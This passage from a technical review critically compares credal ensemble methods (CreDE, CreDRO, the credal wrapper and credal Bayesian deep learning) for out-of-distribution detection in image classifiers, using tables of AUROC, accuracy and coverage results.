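The order is the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and on ImageNet. The last row is 0 by definition, because a set made from a single prediction has only one point and so its entropy difference is 0 for every image. When no predictions are discarded, credal ensembling differs from the credal wrapper only in using the convex hull instead of intervals, and the wrapper is 0.2 to 0.3 points ahead on all five foreign datasets.

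The sweep shows that discarding outliers does not help detection. It is weaker evidence that the outliers matter more than other members, because each step also shrinks the ensemble. Löhr and colleagues did not run the cleaner test of discarding the same number of members at random, but the ensemble-size experiment with the wrapper gives a rough idea of the result. Going from 20 ordinary members to 3 in that experiment lost 3.7 points against SVHN, close to the 3.4 lost in the sweep by going from 20 members to the 2 closest to the centre. The architectures and training differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the loss comes from having fewer members, whichever ones they are. Removing the four most distant predictions out of twenty lowers the AUROC by half a point or less, so most of the separation between familiar and foreign images is already present in the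 members that agree best.

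## Credal deep ensembles and CreDRO: training members for a shifted test set

The credal wrapper uses an ordinary ensemble, whose members differ only by chance. Wang and colleagues argue in the CreDRO paper that disagreement between such members mainly shows how sensitive training is to randomness. They want epistemic uncertainty to cover the possibility that the test data will differ from the training data. The same group built that possibility into training, first in credal deep ensembles (CreDE) and then in CreDRO.

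### Training on the hardest examples

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training images, which is the right thing to do if the test images come from the same distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation drops that assumption and prepares for the worst test distribution within some range of the training distribution. In the version that matters here, an adversary may change how much each training image counts, and the network has to do well whatever the adversary chooses. With N images and a weight wₙ for each, training minimises

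the largest possible value of (1/N) · Σ wₙ · lossₙ, where 0 ≤ wₙ ≤ 1/δ and Σ wₙ = N

The number δ limits how much weight the adversary can give any one image. If δ is 1, every weight must be 1 and the objective is the ordinary average loss. If δ is 0.5, no image can count more than double, so the adversary raises the average most by doubling the weight of the half with the highest losses and giving the rest no weight. For four images with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, the ordinary average is 0.5, and the robust objective with δ = 0.5 is the average of the two highest losses, 0.85. In general, the robust objective is the average loss over the fraction δ of images with the highest losses.

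Networks learn from small batches, so in practice the selection happens within each batch. With 128 images and δ = 0.5, training computes all 128 losses but updates the weights using only the 64 highest. This may help if images with a high loss often belong to groups that are rare in the training data, such as cats photographed from an odd angle, but much more common in a future test set.

But the adversary can only reweight images in the training set, so it cannot add house numbers to a set of animals and vehicles. The theory therefore covers a test set with a larger share of unusual cat images, and gives no direct guarantee for OOD detection, which provides most of the evidence for both methods. The adversary may also give more weight to images whose loss is high because they are mislabeled.

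### CreDE: a learned interval for every class

In *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024) built CreDE from networks called CreNets, whose modified last layer outputs two numbers per class, the midpoint and the half-width of an interval of raw scores. These score intervals must then be converted to probability intervals, but applying softmax separately to the lower and upper ends can put a class's lower bound above its upper bound. In the paper's example with three classes, the lower scores (−1, 0, 1) become 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, while the upper scores (0, 1, 3) become 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844, so the bounds are reversed for the first two classes.

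CreNets use a modified softmax instead. To compute a bound for one class, it takes that class's lower or upper score and sets every other class to its midpoint:

L(i) = exp(lowᵢ) / (exp(lowᵢ) + Σ exp(midₖ)), U(i) = exp(highᵢ) / (exp(highᵢ) + Σ exp(midₖ)), with both sums over the other classes k

For the same scores, this gives intervals of 0.039 to 0.100, 0.111 to 0.254 and 0.547 to 0.899. The lower bounds always sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so the credal set they define is never empty.

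The loss has two parts:

- the average of −log₂ U(true class) over the whole batch
- the average of −log₂ L(true class) over the share δ of the batch with the highest such loss

The upper bound is thus trained in the ordinary way and the lower bound on the hard images. Wang and colleagues call the upper bound optimistic and the lower one pessimistic about future data, and they interpret the distance between them as epistemic uncertainty. This distance depends on the selection of hard images, and when they set δ to 1, the two bounds collapsed to a single value.

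CreDE averages the ends of its members' intervals instead of taking the extremes, as the wrapper does. If one member gives a class the interval 0.6 to 0.8 and another gives it 0.3 to 0.5, CreDE returns 0.45 to 0.65, whereas taking the extremes would return 0.3 to 0.8. Disagreement between members therefore does not widen the final interval. Wang and colleagues chose averaging because, with enough members, the effect of random starts should average out and leave only the doubt about future data. They also tested taking the extremes with two to ten members, which inflated the uncertainty on every dataset and made the detection scores fluctuate, while the scores for averaged intervals improved as members were added.

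### The 2024 results

The experiments compared ensembles of five CreNets (δ = 0.5) with ordinary ensembles of five networks. As in the wrapper experiments, each average covers 15 ensembles drawn from a pool of 15 trained networks. The table gives AUROC × 100, and its last column compares CreDE's epistemic score with the better of the ordinary ensemble's two scores.

| Network | Familiar / foreign data | Ensemble: mutual information | Ensemble: entropy of the average | CreDE: entropy difference | CreDE against the better ensemble score |
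|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 89.58 | 94.80 | 96.55 | +1.75 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 86.87 | 88.80 | 88.10 | −0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 73.83 | 78.53 | 78.55 | +0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 / Tiny-ImageNet | 78.80 | 80.75 | 82.54 | +1.79 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet / ImageNet-O | 65.03 | 50.20 | 67.82 | +2.79 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 82.19 | 84.50 | 87.68 | +3.18 |
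| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 78.58 | 79.40 | 82.56 | +3.16 |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 77.71 | 79.80 | 88.57 | +8.77 |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 82.27 | 83.81 | 88.73 | +4.92 |

The paper's main comparison is with mutual information, which CreDE beats in all nine rows by 1.2 to 10.9 points. On ResNet-50, most of that lead disappears against the entropy of the average. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the margin falls from 7 points to 0.9 when Wang and colleagues compare total uncertainty for both methods.

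The leads on VGG16 and ViT-B remain after this correction but have other problems. The ordinary VGG16 ensemble classifies 85.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In the group's later wrapper paper, an ordinary VGG16 ensemble reached 93.6%, and its AUROC against SVHN with plain mutual information was 89.74, which is higher than CreDE's here. The largest lead in the table is on ViT-B, where the CreNets trained for 40 epochs and reached 93.6% accuracy, while the ordinary networks trained for 25 epochs and reached 90.4%. On ImageNet, the CreNets were also retrained for longer, five epochs compared with three, and at a higher learning rate.

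For ResNet-50 on CIFAR, the ordinary ensembles' scores are identical to those in the wrapper paper, so both papers apparently used the same networks and the two credal methods can be compared directly. CreDE scores higher on CIFAR-10 against SVHN (96.55 to 93.77) and CIFAR-100 against Tiny-ImageNet (82.54 to 81.00). The wrapper scores higher on CIFAR-10 against Tiny-ImageNet (88.78 to 88.10) and CIFAR-100 against SVHN (80.22 to 78.55). In these tests, CreDE's special training gave no consistent advantage over deriving intervals from the existing ensemble's predictions.

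One result does suggest that CreNets learn something useful. The wrapper lost half or more of its gain when the generalised Hartley measure, which depends only on the size of the credal set, replaced the entropy difference. CreDE's Hartley scores, however, are slightly higher than its entropy scores on all four ResNet-50 CIFAR pairs and at most 0.7 points lower on VGG16. The widths of the learned intervals seem to be enough to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. On ImageNet the Hartley score falls to 63.46, below the score for mutual information, but Wang and colleagues had to merge a thousand classes into ten to compute it.

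CreDE was also more accurate than the ordinary ensemble on familiar data, with accuracies of 93.7% against 93.3% on CIFAR-10, about 79.6% against 75.8% on CIFAR-100 and 78.5% against 77.9% on ImageNet. Gillis and Trappenberg call performance on familiar data comparable, which is fair for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not for CIFAR-100.

An appendix adds three Bayesian baselines, MC dropout and the variational networks BNN-R and BNN-F, each with ten passes per image. All the networks here are ResNet-50s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at its original 32×32 pixels, whereas the main experiments use images enlarged to 224×224.

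| Method | SVHN: epistemic | SVHN: total | Tiny-ImageNet: epistemic | Tiny-ImageNet: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreDE | 79.14 | 81.00 | 82.85 | 84.06 |
| Deep ensemble | 73.53 | 77.93 | 76.13 | 80.22 |
| BNN-R | 70.30 | 73.37 | 72.91 | 73.98 |
| BNN-F | 70.15 | 73.77 | 73.66 | 74.57 |
| MC dropout, 10% of units off | 74.19 | 76.92 | 75.04 | 77.48 |
| MC dropout, 40% of units off | 61.66 | 79.25 | 67.24 | 76.04 |

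CreDE leads the variational networks by 7 to 10 points whichever type of uncertainty is used. These margins are large, but the variational networks do badly in absolute terms, and even CreDE scores only 79 against SVHN here, compared with almost 97 in the main experiments. MC dropout's results depend heavily on its settings. With 40% of the units off, it has the worst score in the table using epistemic uncertainty but the second-best score against SVHN using total uncertainty.

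In another appendix, Wang and colleagues tested whether training on hard examples was enough by itself. They trained ordinary networks, which don't predict intervals, on the hardest half of every batch and combined them into ensembles. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.8% to 68.3% on CIFAR-100. Detection by mutual information got worse on three of the four CIFAR pairs, by 2.3 to 3.5 points, and improved by half a point on the fourth. So in these 2024 tests, this kind of training was harmful unless it was combined with an ordinary loss, as it is in CreDE, which applies one to the upper bound.

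The value of δ had little effect on out-of-distribution detection. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.97 cut the average epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 from 0.36 to 0.02 bits, but the AUROC against Tiny-ImageNet stayed between 88.3 and 89.9. The intervals also became much narrower on Tiny-ImageNet images, and AUROC depends only on how the images rank by uncertainty.

### CreDRO: a different share for each member

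CreDRO returns to ordinary networks with one softmax output. Every member trains on the hardest part of each batch, and the size of that part varies across the ensemble. If M is the number of members and δ_G is the smallest share, member i gets

δᵢ = δ_G + (1 − δ_G) · (i − 1) / (M − 1)

The shares thus rise in equal steps from δ_G to 1. The table below shows the result for five members, batches of 128 images and the default δ_G of 0.5. The last row shows the mildest setting that Wang and colleagues tried.

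| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the batch, δ_G = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| Images used, δ_G = 0.5 | 64 | 80 | 96 | 112 | 128 |
| Images used, δ_G = 0.9 | 115 | 118 | 121 | 124 | 128 |

Member 1 is trained under the most pessimistic assumption about the test set, and member 5 is trained as an ordinary network. Wang and colleagues do not let the share of highest-loss images used from each batch fall below 0.5, because a share of 0.3 would leave only 38 images with very high losses and make training unstable. At test time CreDRO works the same way as the credal wrapper. It relies entirely on disagreement between members, which CreDE averages away. Sorting the losses adds little training time, with five members taking about 5% longer to train than an ordinary ensemble.

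The main experiment, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, copies the set-up of Löhr and colleagues. Twenty ResNet-18 networks are trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and the whole procedure is run three times. The experiment uses five out-of-distribution datasets. It compares CreDRO with the usual baselines and with a control called EN-DRO, which has the same members as CreDRO but is scored by mutual information instead of intervals.

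| Method (20 members, AUROC × 100) | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 94.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| EN-DRO | 95.7 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 94.0 | 90.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 89.0 |
| Credal ensembling | 95.5 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 88.8 |
| CreRL | 94.8 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| CreDE | 94.3 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 88.4 |
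| **CreDRO** | **97.4** | **92.7** | **92.5** | **96.4** | **91.1** |

CreDRO is first on all five datasets, by 0.7 to 2.1 points over the best older method, and the spread between runs is 0.3 points or less. (Credal Bayesian deep learning was also in the comparison and came last among the credal methods everywhere.)

The 20-member figures for the credal baselines match those Löhr and colleagues published a year earlier to the last digit, so Wang and colleagues probably reused them instead of training the networks again. The results against ImageNet also suggest this. Between 15 and 20 members, the scores of all four credal baselines drop by 0.9 to 1.2 points, while the deep ensemble, EN-DRO and CreDRO each gain 0.2. Adding members should not hurt four methods at once. CreDRO's lead over the wrapper on that dataset is 1.0 point with 15 members and 2.1 with 20, and the smaller figure is more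 reliable.

The CreDE in these tables is probably weaker than the original, and its 94.3 against SVHN is lower than the deep ensemble's 94.8. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* mentions that the official CreDE code exists only in TensorFlow, so Löhr and colleagues wrote their own version, which has since served as the baseline. Its intervals average only 0.0009 wide per class on CIFAR-10 test images, against 0.021 for the wrapper. Löhr and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, which pulls the lower bound towards the upper one. But the CreNets of 2024 had an average epistemic uncertainty of 0.36 bits on the same images, which such narrow intervals could not produce. Longer training may explain the difference.

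### Splitting the gain between training and reading

With EN-DRO and the wrapper in the same table, one can separate what the training adds from what the intervals add. For CIFAR-100, the near OOD set, the four combinations are:

| How the members trained | Scored by mutual information | Read as class intervals |
|---|---|---|
| On all images | 90.6 (deep ensemble) | 91.6 (credal wrapper) |
| On different shares of hard images | 91.6 (EN-DRO) | 92.5 (CreDRO) |

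The training and the intervals each add about a point, for a total of 1.9 points. On the other four datasets, the training adds 0.9 to 1.1 points under mutual information, and the intervals then add another 1.1 to 2.4. The intervals account for half of CreDRO's lead over the deep ensemble on ImageNet and roughly two thirds of it on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. This part of the lead is the same gain the wrapper gave, and it has the same weakness. The table omits the entropy of the average, which was the stronger score for ordinary ensembles in the wrapper experiments.

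EN-DRO's success also contrasts with the 2024 control, in which training on hard examples made ordinary ensembles worse. In 2024 all five members trained on the hardest half, while EN-DRO's members use between half and all of each batch, and the architectures and training schedules also differ. Still, training on hard examples evidently does not always help.

### Ensemble size and the shape of the set

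Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5, 10 and 15 members, and CreDRO stays first on every dataset. Against CIFAR-100, it scores 91.4, 92.1, 92.4 and 92.5 with 5, 10, 15 and 20 members, and the wrapper scores about a point lower (90.4, 91.1, 91.5, 91.6). Most of the improvement comes from increasing the ensemble from five to ten members. Five CreDRO members beat a deep ensemble of twenty on all five foreign datasets, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, and roughly match the wrapper with twenty. This is the best practical argument for the method, since training takes most of the compute.

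They also compared the interval set with the convex hull of the same predictions. The intervals performed better in all twenty combinations of dataset and ensemble size. The difference was 0.4 to 1.0 points with five members and 0.2 to 0.4 with twenty, which is similar to the wrapper's lead of 0.2 to 0.3 over credal ensembling in Löhr and colleagues' experiments. They attribute the result to the interval set being larger, which raises uncertainty more for foreign images than for familiar ones. For familiar images, the average entropy difference is only 6% higher with intervals than with the hull for five members, and 8.5% higher for twenty.

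A user would hardly notice this difference. With five members and a threshold that catches 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the intervals wrongly flag 29.8% of the familiar images and the hull flags 29.9%. Even with an AUROC above 91, then, more than one familiar image in four raises a false alarm. The stronger reason to prefer intervals is speed. Finding the highest entropy in a hull requires a search over weights for all members, and in the paper's timings for five members, the hull of credal ensembling took about two and a half times as long as the wrapper's intervals.

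### Wrong labels among the hard examples

Training on high-loss images should be risky if some labels are wrong. With 20% of the labels scrambled, a batch of 128 images contains up to about 25 wrong labels. If those images all had high losses, they would make up about 40% of the 64 images that the most pessimistic member trains on. Wang and colleagues tested this by scrambling 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and leaving the test images unchanged. They also added a variant of CreDRO that selects the same share of each batch at random instead of by loss. All ensembles have five members.

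| AUROC × 100 | SVHN: clean labels | SVHN: 10% wrong | SVHN: 20% wrong | CIFAR-100: clean labels | CIFAR-100: 10% wrong | CIFAR-100: 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreDRO | 96.6 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 83.6 |
| CreDRO, random selection | – | 88.7 | 83.8 | – | 84.9 | 78.9 |
| Credal wrapper | 93.8 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 86.2 | 81.7 |
| CreDE | 93.2 | 86.4 | 81.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |

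CreDRO does worse as the noise increases but keeps the highest score in every column of the table. However, CreDE scores higher against Fashion-MNIST with 20% wrong labels, at 93.3 to CreDRO's 89.8.

Selecting by loss beats selecting at random by 2.2 to 5.1 points in the table, so the benefit does not come only from giving each member less data. With 20% wrong labels, the member that trained on the hardest half also classified more test images correctly than the member that trained on everything (85.4% against 83.8%). Wang and colleagues suggest that a wrongly labelled image has an erratic loss, so it drops in and out of the selection, while an image from a rare group stays in. This is plausible, but they infer it from the scores and did not measure which images the members selected.

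### More accurate members

The CreDRO members are also better classifiers. On clean CIFAR-10 they average 95.4% accuracy, against 94.3% for the members behind the credal wrapper. The averaged prediction of all twenty members is 96.4% accurate, compared with 95.7% for the deep ensemble, and is slightly better calibrated. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the robust training. If so, it is a merit of the method, but it makes the detection scores harder to interpret. A network that classifies familiar images better tends to be more certain about them, so unfamiliar images stand out more, whatever the ensemble's disagreement represents. Consistent with this account, CreDRO's intervals on familiar test images are narrower than the wrapper's, averaging 0.018 against 0.021, although the varied training was meant to make members differ more.

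The label-noise experiment gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy affects AUROC. When wrong labels lower the accuracy of the wrapper's members, its AUROC against CIFAR-100 falls by about 0.9 points for every point of accuracy lost. At that rate, the 1.1 points of extra accuracy would add about one point of AUROC, which is the whole training gain in the table of four combinations. Wrong labels are an unusual way of making a network less accurate, so the match could be a coincidence.

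It is also doubtful that training on hard examples made the members more accurate. In an ensemble of twenty, member 20 has a share of 1, which is ordinary training, yet it reached 95.6%, the highest accuracy. The other nineteen, with shares from 0.5 upwards, lie between 95.2% and 95.5% with no trend. The wrapper's members should have trained the same way as member 20, but they averaged 94.3%. The detection scores are also flat. Against CIFAR-100, five members score 91.4 with δ_G at either 0.5 or 0.9, although at 0.9 every member trains on at least 115 of the 128 images and the method is almost an ordinary ensemble. Wang and colleagues present this as robustness to the setting. But with δ_G at 1 CreDRO would be the credal wrapper, which scores 90.4, and it would be strange for the entire gain to appear between 1 and 0.9 and then stop growing. Some other difference between the CreDRO and wrapper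 training runs is a simpler explanation.

Running the CreDRO code with δ_G set to 1 would settle the matter. The ten-member re-implementation in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* keeps the default of 0.5. The results with wrong labels are harder to attribute to accuracy. With 20% of the labels wrong, the members of CreDRO and of the wrapper are almost equally accurate (84.7% and 84.4%), but CreDRO is still ahead by 1.9 points against CIFAR-100 and 5.2 against SVHN.

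## Credal Bayesian deep learning: many priors against one

CreDRO makes ensemble members differ by varying the assumptions about future test data used for each one. Credal Bayesian deep learning (CBDL) instead varies the assumptions that go into a Bayesian neural network before training. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method a year before the credal wrapper and CreDE appeared, and a journal version followed in 2024.

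Before training, a Bayesian neural network needs a prior over its weights and a likelihood, which is the model that turns weights and an input into class probabilities. For a classifier, choosing the likelihood mostly means choosing the architecture. Nobody has real beliefs about a million weights, so the usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, picked for convenience. Caprio and colleagues argue that choosing a single prior and a single likelihood assumes knowledge the user does not have, so they use several of each.

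### From several priors to one credal set

The procedure has four steps:

1. The user picks K priors and S likelihoods. Caprio and colleagues consider two to five of each enough.
2. A variational network learns an approximate posterior for every pair, which takes K × S training runs. Four priors and three architectures would need twelve.
3. For a new image, each network returns one distribution over the classes, averaged over random draws of its weights.
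4. The convex hull of these K × S distributions is the credal set.

The hull also covers priors for which nobody trained a network. Suppose a user would rather believe a mixture of two priors, with weight β on the first and 1 − β on the second. With the same likelihood, Bayes' rule turns the mixture into a mixture of the two posteriors:

posterior = w · posterior₁ + (1 − w) · posterior₂, where w = β·m₁ / (β·m₁ + (1 − β)·m₂)

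Here m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that the two priors give to the training data. For any β, the prediction lies between those of the two trained networks, which is why Caprio and colleagues describe the method as an infinite ensemble built from finitely many networks. This holds for exact posteriors, but two different posteriors can have the same variational approximation. If all of them did, the set would shrink to a point and the measured epistemic uncertainty would be zero, though Caprio and colleagues think this is highly unlikely.

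To get a set of answers at, say, the 90% level, one finds the smallest group of classes that holds at least 90% of the probability for each network, then combines the groups. In the paper's example, which has five classes, one distribution gives the first two 0.7 and 0.25, so two are enough. The other two distributions begin 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, so each needs three. The combined set is the first three classes, and every distribution in the credal set gives them a total probability of at least 0.9. A user who needs one answer takes the class whose lowest probability across the distributions is highest, which here is the first class, at 0.5.

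The theoretical argument for robustness is that the credal set is never farther from the true distribution than any of its members. That is correct but weak, since it follows from the set containing those members. The set of all distributions, for example, would have distance zero from the truth but be useless.

### An uncertainty score that can miss disagreement

Caprio and colleagues use the entropy difference, but they avoid the numerical search for the highest entropy in the hull. The lowest entropy needs no search, because mixing distributions never produces an entropy below the lowest one in the mixture. For the epistemic part they give a range:

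highest H(pᵢ) − lowest H(pᵢ) ≤ epistemic uncertainty ≤ highest H(pᵢ) − lowest H(pᵢ) + log(K × S)

The highest and lowest values here are taken over only the networks' own predictions. In the image experiments, Caprio and colleagues use the lower end of this range as the score, reasoning that the upper end differs from it by a constant and so shows the same trend. But the true value can lie anywhere in between, and with four networks the range is 2 bits wide, compared with a maximum possible entropy of 3.32 bits for ten classes.

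Two inputs show what can go wrong. For input C, four networks are each certain of a different class. For input D, three networks are certain of "cat" and the fourth assigns probability 0.5 to each of "cat" and "dog".

| Entropies in bits | Input C | Input D |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy of a single network | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest entropy of a single network | 0 | 0 |
| **Lower end of the range** | **0** | **1** |
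| Highest entropy in the hull | 2 | 1 |
| **Entropy difference of the credal set** | **2** | **1** |

The networks completely contradict each other on input C, but its score is zero because the lower end measures how much the networks differ in confidence, not whether they favour different classes. Caprio and colleagues attribute the method's detection results to disagreement within the credal set, which this score only partly measures.

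### Image tests against other Bayesian networks

The image experiments use CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST. For each dataset, Caprio and colleagues trained four variational ResNet-20 networks for 200 epochs and averaged 20 weight draws per prediction. The four networks share one architecture, so S is 1. They differ in the random seed. Caprio and colleagues equate this with having four priors, but they list no prior means or variances. If the seed changed only where training started, the experiment compared four runs under one prior and did not test the method's central idea.

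The first baseline is the most accurate of the four networks on its own, scored by mutual information between its weight draws. The second is an ensemble of the same four networks, scored by a rule that Cobb and colleagues used in 2019 to analyse exoplanet atmospheres. The rule takes the average variance of the members' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of their means as epistemic uncertainty.

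Each network then had to identify inputs from the other three datasets as out-of-distribution. The table gives AUROC × 100. The last column uses the ensemble's aleatoric score in reverse order, for a reason explained below.

| Familiar / foreign data | CBDL: epistemic | Ensemble: epistemic | Single network: mutual information | Single network: average entropy | Ensemble: aleatoric, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
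| CIFAR-10 / MNIST | 90.5 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 / Fashion-MNIST | 92.0 | 81.6 | 80.8 | 93.7 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 85.1 | 78.9 | 82.6 | 90.9 | 88.3 |
| MNIST / CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 88.2 | 96.0 |
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 95.6 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST / SVHN | 97.1 | 80.8 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST / CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 87.9 |
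| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 92.5 | 77.0 | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST / SVHN | 97.2 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 97.9 | 89.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| SVHN / MNIST | 78.1 | 77.7 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 79.5 |
| SVHN / Fashion-MNIST | 96.7 | 89.9 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 97.0 |

CBDL beats the ensemble on epistemic scores in all twelve rows and the single network in eleven. Its lead over the single network shrinks when that network is judged by its better score, as with deep ensembles in the wrapper experiments. CBDL then wins seven rows and loses five, and the losses include all three rows with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

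The ensemble baseline's aleatoric uncertainty falls on images from another dataset, from 0.076 on CIFAR-10 test images to 0.044 on MNIST, and falls further as corruption gets worse. Caprio and colleagues call this counterintuitive and count it against the ensemble. The cause is probably the formula, which seems to take the variance across the ten class probabilities. Variance makes sense for a predicted number, but across class probabilities it is highest, at 0.09, when the prediction is certain, and zero when all classes are equally likely. The reported values fit this reading. If it is right, the score measures confidence, and reversing it gives a proper uncertainty score. The reversed ensemble beats CBDL in six of the twelve rows, and the two averages are 92.2 and 92.4.

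CBDL's average epistemic uncertainty is nearly the same on MNIST test images (0.188) and SVHN images (0.190), which is hard to reconcile with its AUROC of 97.1 for telling them apart. Both results can be true only if a few MNIST images have extremely high uncertainty scores.

For the corrupted versions of the four datasets, Caprio and colleagues report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, averaged over five levels of severity:

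| Corrupted test set | Single network | Ensemble | CBDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.882 | 0.881 |
| MNIST | 0.597 | 0.762 | 0.788 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.433 | 0.531 | 0.560 |
| SVHN | 0.627 | 0.697 | 0.695 |

CBDL and the ensemble tie on the two colour datasets, and CBDL leads by almost 0.03 on the two greyscale ones. The single network's scores look too low to be right, because rejecting images at random would give an area close to the accuracy. The network classifies clean CIFAR-10 images with 90% accuracy, and its uncertainty is almost the same on images with the mildest brightness changes, yet its area for images with altered brightness is 0.737. The tested thresholds may cover only part of this network's rejection range.

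### Racing cars and insulin pumps

CBDL also works for predicting numbers, and Caprio and colleagues tested it on two control problems. In the first, networks predict where a simulated model racing car will go next. The data come from cars driving four lines around a copy of the Spielberg track, with 34,686 training examples. For the shifted test, the networks trained on cars taking the left, right and centre lines, then predicted the positions of cars on the fastest line, which takes the bends differently. Caprio and colleagues measured coverage, the share of time steps at which the car's true position lay inside the predicted region.

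In the shifted test, the ensemble's regions covered 95.0% of single steps at the 95% level and 98.0% at the 99% level, while CBDL's covered 98.8% and 99.5%. The ensemble therefore met the 95% target but fell short at 99%, and CBDL exceeded both. Higher coverage is to be expected, since CBDL merges the regions of all the networks and Caprio and colleagues describe the merged region as broader than the ensemble's. They do not report how much broader, which matters because a larger region leaves less room for a planner that must avoid every place where a rival might be.

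The second problem is an artificial pancreas, a controller that measures blood glucose and doses insulin through a pump. Small networks forecast the glucose level of a virtual patient from the UVa-Padova diabetes simulator, and the controller picks doses that keep the forecast interval away from dangerous values (below 70 or above 300 mg/dl). The 28,400 training examples contain no meals, but in the test the patient eats without any warning to the controller.

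The score is the percentage reduction in time spent at dangerous levels relative to the ensemble. If the patient spent 10% of the time there under the ensemble, a 5.5% improvement would reduce that to 9.45%. In one version, the four networks differ in their seed. The other version, in which they have 10, 20, 30 or 40 units per layer, is the only experiment in the paper that varies the likelihood.

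| Networks differ in | 90% level | 95% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | −5.8% | +5.5% | +0.6% |
| Architecture | −6.6% | +0.9% | +0.3% |

Caprio and colleagues conclude that CBDL is preferable when users need a high level of certainty. But the gain almost disappears at the highest level, the losses at 90% are larger than any gain, and they report no measure of variation between runs. For a virtual patient with unannounced meals, differences of under 1% could easily be noise.

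### Why there was no deep ensemble

Caprio and colleagues explain that they compare only with Bayesian methods because other comparisons would be hard to justify or unfair. A prior encodes what the user knows before seeing the data, and non-Bayesian methods have no equivalent. Their example is conformal prediction, which makes any classifier output a set of plausible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It needs no prior, and the size of its sets mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

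This fits conformal prediction better than it fits deep ensembles, because the formulas used to combine the predictions of four Bayesian networks can also be applied to an ensemble's predictions. The priors in the image tests also came from random seeds, so they contained no knowledge that an ensemble would lack.

A better defence of the design is that comparing CBDL with an ensemble of the same four networks isolates the effect of reading them as a credal set, which is what made the wrapper experiments informative. But this comparison does not help a user choose a method, because the user could instead train four ordinary networks and run each image through them in four passes, where CBDL with 20 weight draws per network needs 80. Caprio and colleagues advise users who care most about computing time to choose non-Bayesian methods, and recommend CBDL for safety-critical uses. Their experiments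 don't test whether CBDL is more reliable than a deep ensemble in those uses. They also cite a 2024 benchmark in which deep ensembles came out best on ImageNet, and count it in CBDL's favour because CBDL beat an ensemble in their tests, but that ensemble consisted of variational networks. Wang and colleagues, in the CreDRO paper, list difficulty with large datasets and architectures among the practical limits of Bayesian networks.

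### Rebuilding the method from its description

In 2025, Löhr and colleagues wanted to use CBDL as a baseline but found no public code or implementation details, and they report that its authors did not answer several messages. The journal version of the CBDL paper states the architecture, learning rate and number of epochs and announces a code repository, but it gives no prior settings for the image networks. Hofman and colleagues describe undocumented settings and questionable reproducibility as general problems in the field.

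Löhr and colleagues therefore had to choose the priors themselves. They drew prior means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 0.1 and 2, and trained 20 variational ResNet-18 networks. At test time they took a single weight draw from each network, formed the convex hull and scored its uncertainty by the full entropy difference. Their version differs from the original in its networks, its sampling and its uncertainty score.

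Even the priors may have had little influence. Variational training balances fitting the data against a penalty for moving away from the prior. If the loss is averaged over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, as is common, Bayes' rule gives this penalty a weight of 1/50,000, or 0.00002. Löhr and colleagues needed a weight 200 times smaller, 0.0000001, to make training work.

The rebuilt members average 87.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (range 85.4% to 88.2%), compared with 94.3% for the members behind the credal wrapper. Using one draw per network probably lowers accuracy somewhat, since averaging several draws cancels part of the noise. But the original members, with 20 draws and a much smaller architecture, reached only 89% to 90%. The table compares the rebuilt method's detection scores with those of ordinary ensembles of 20 from the same setting. Löhr and colleagues did not include a plain deep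 ensemble, so the ensemble row comes from the CreDRO paper.

| Method (20 members, AUROC × 100) | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CBDL | 90.7 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 85.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
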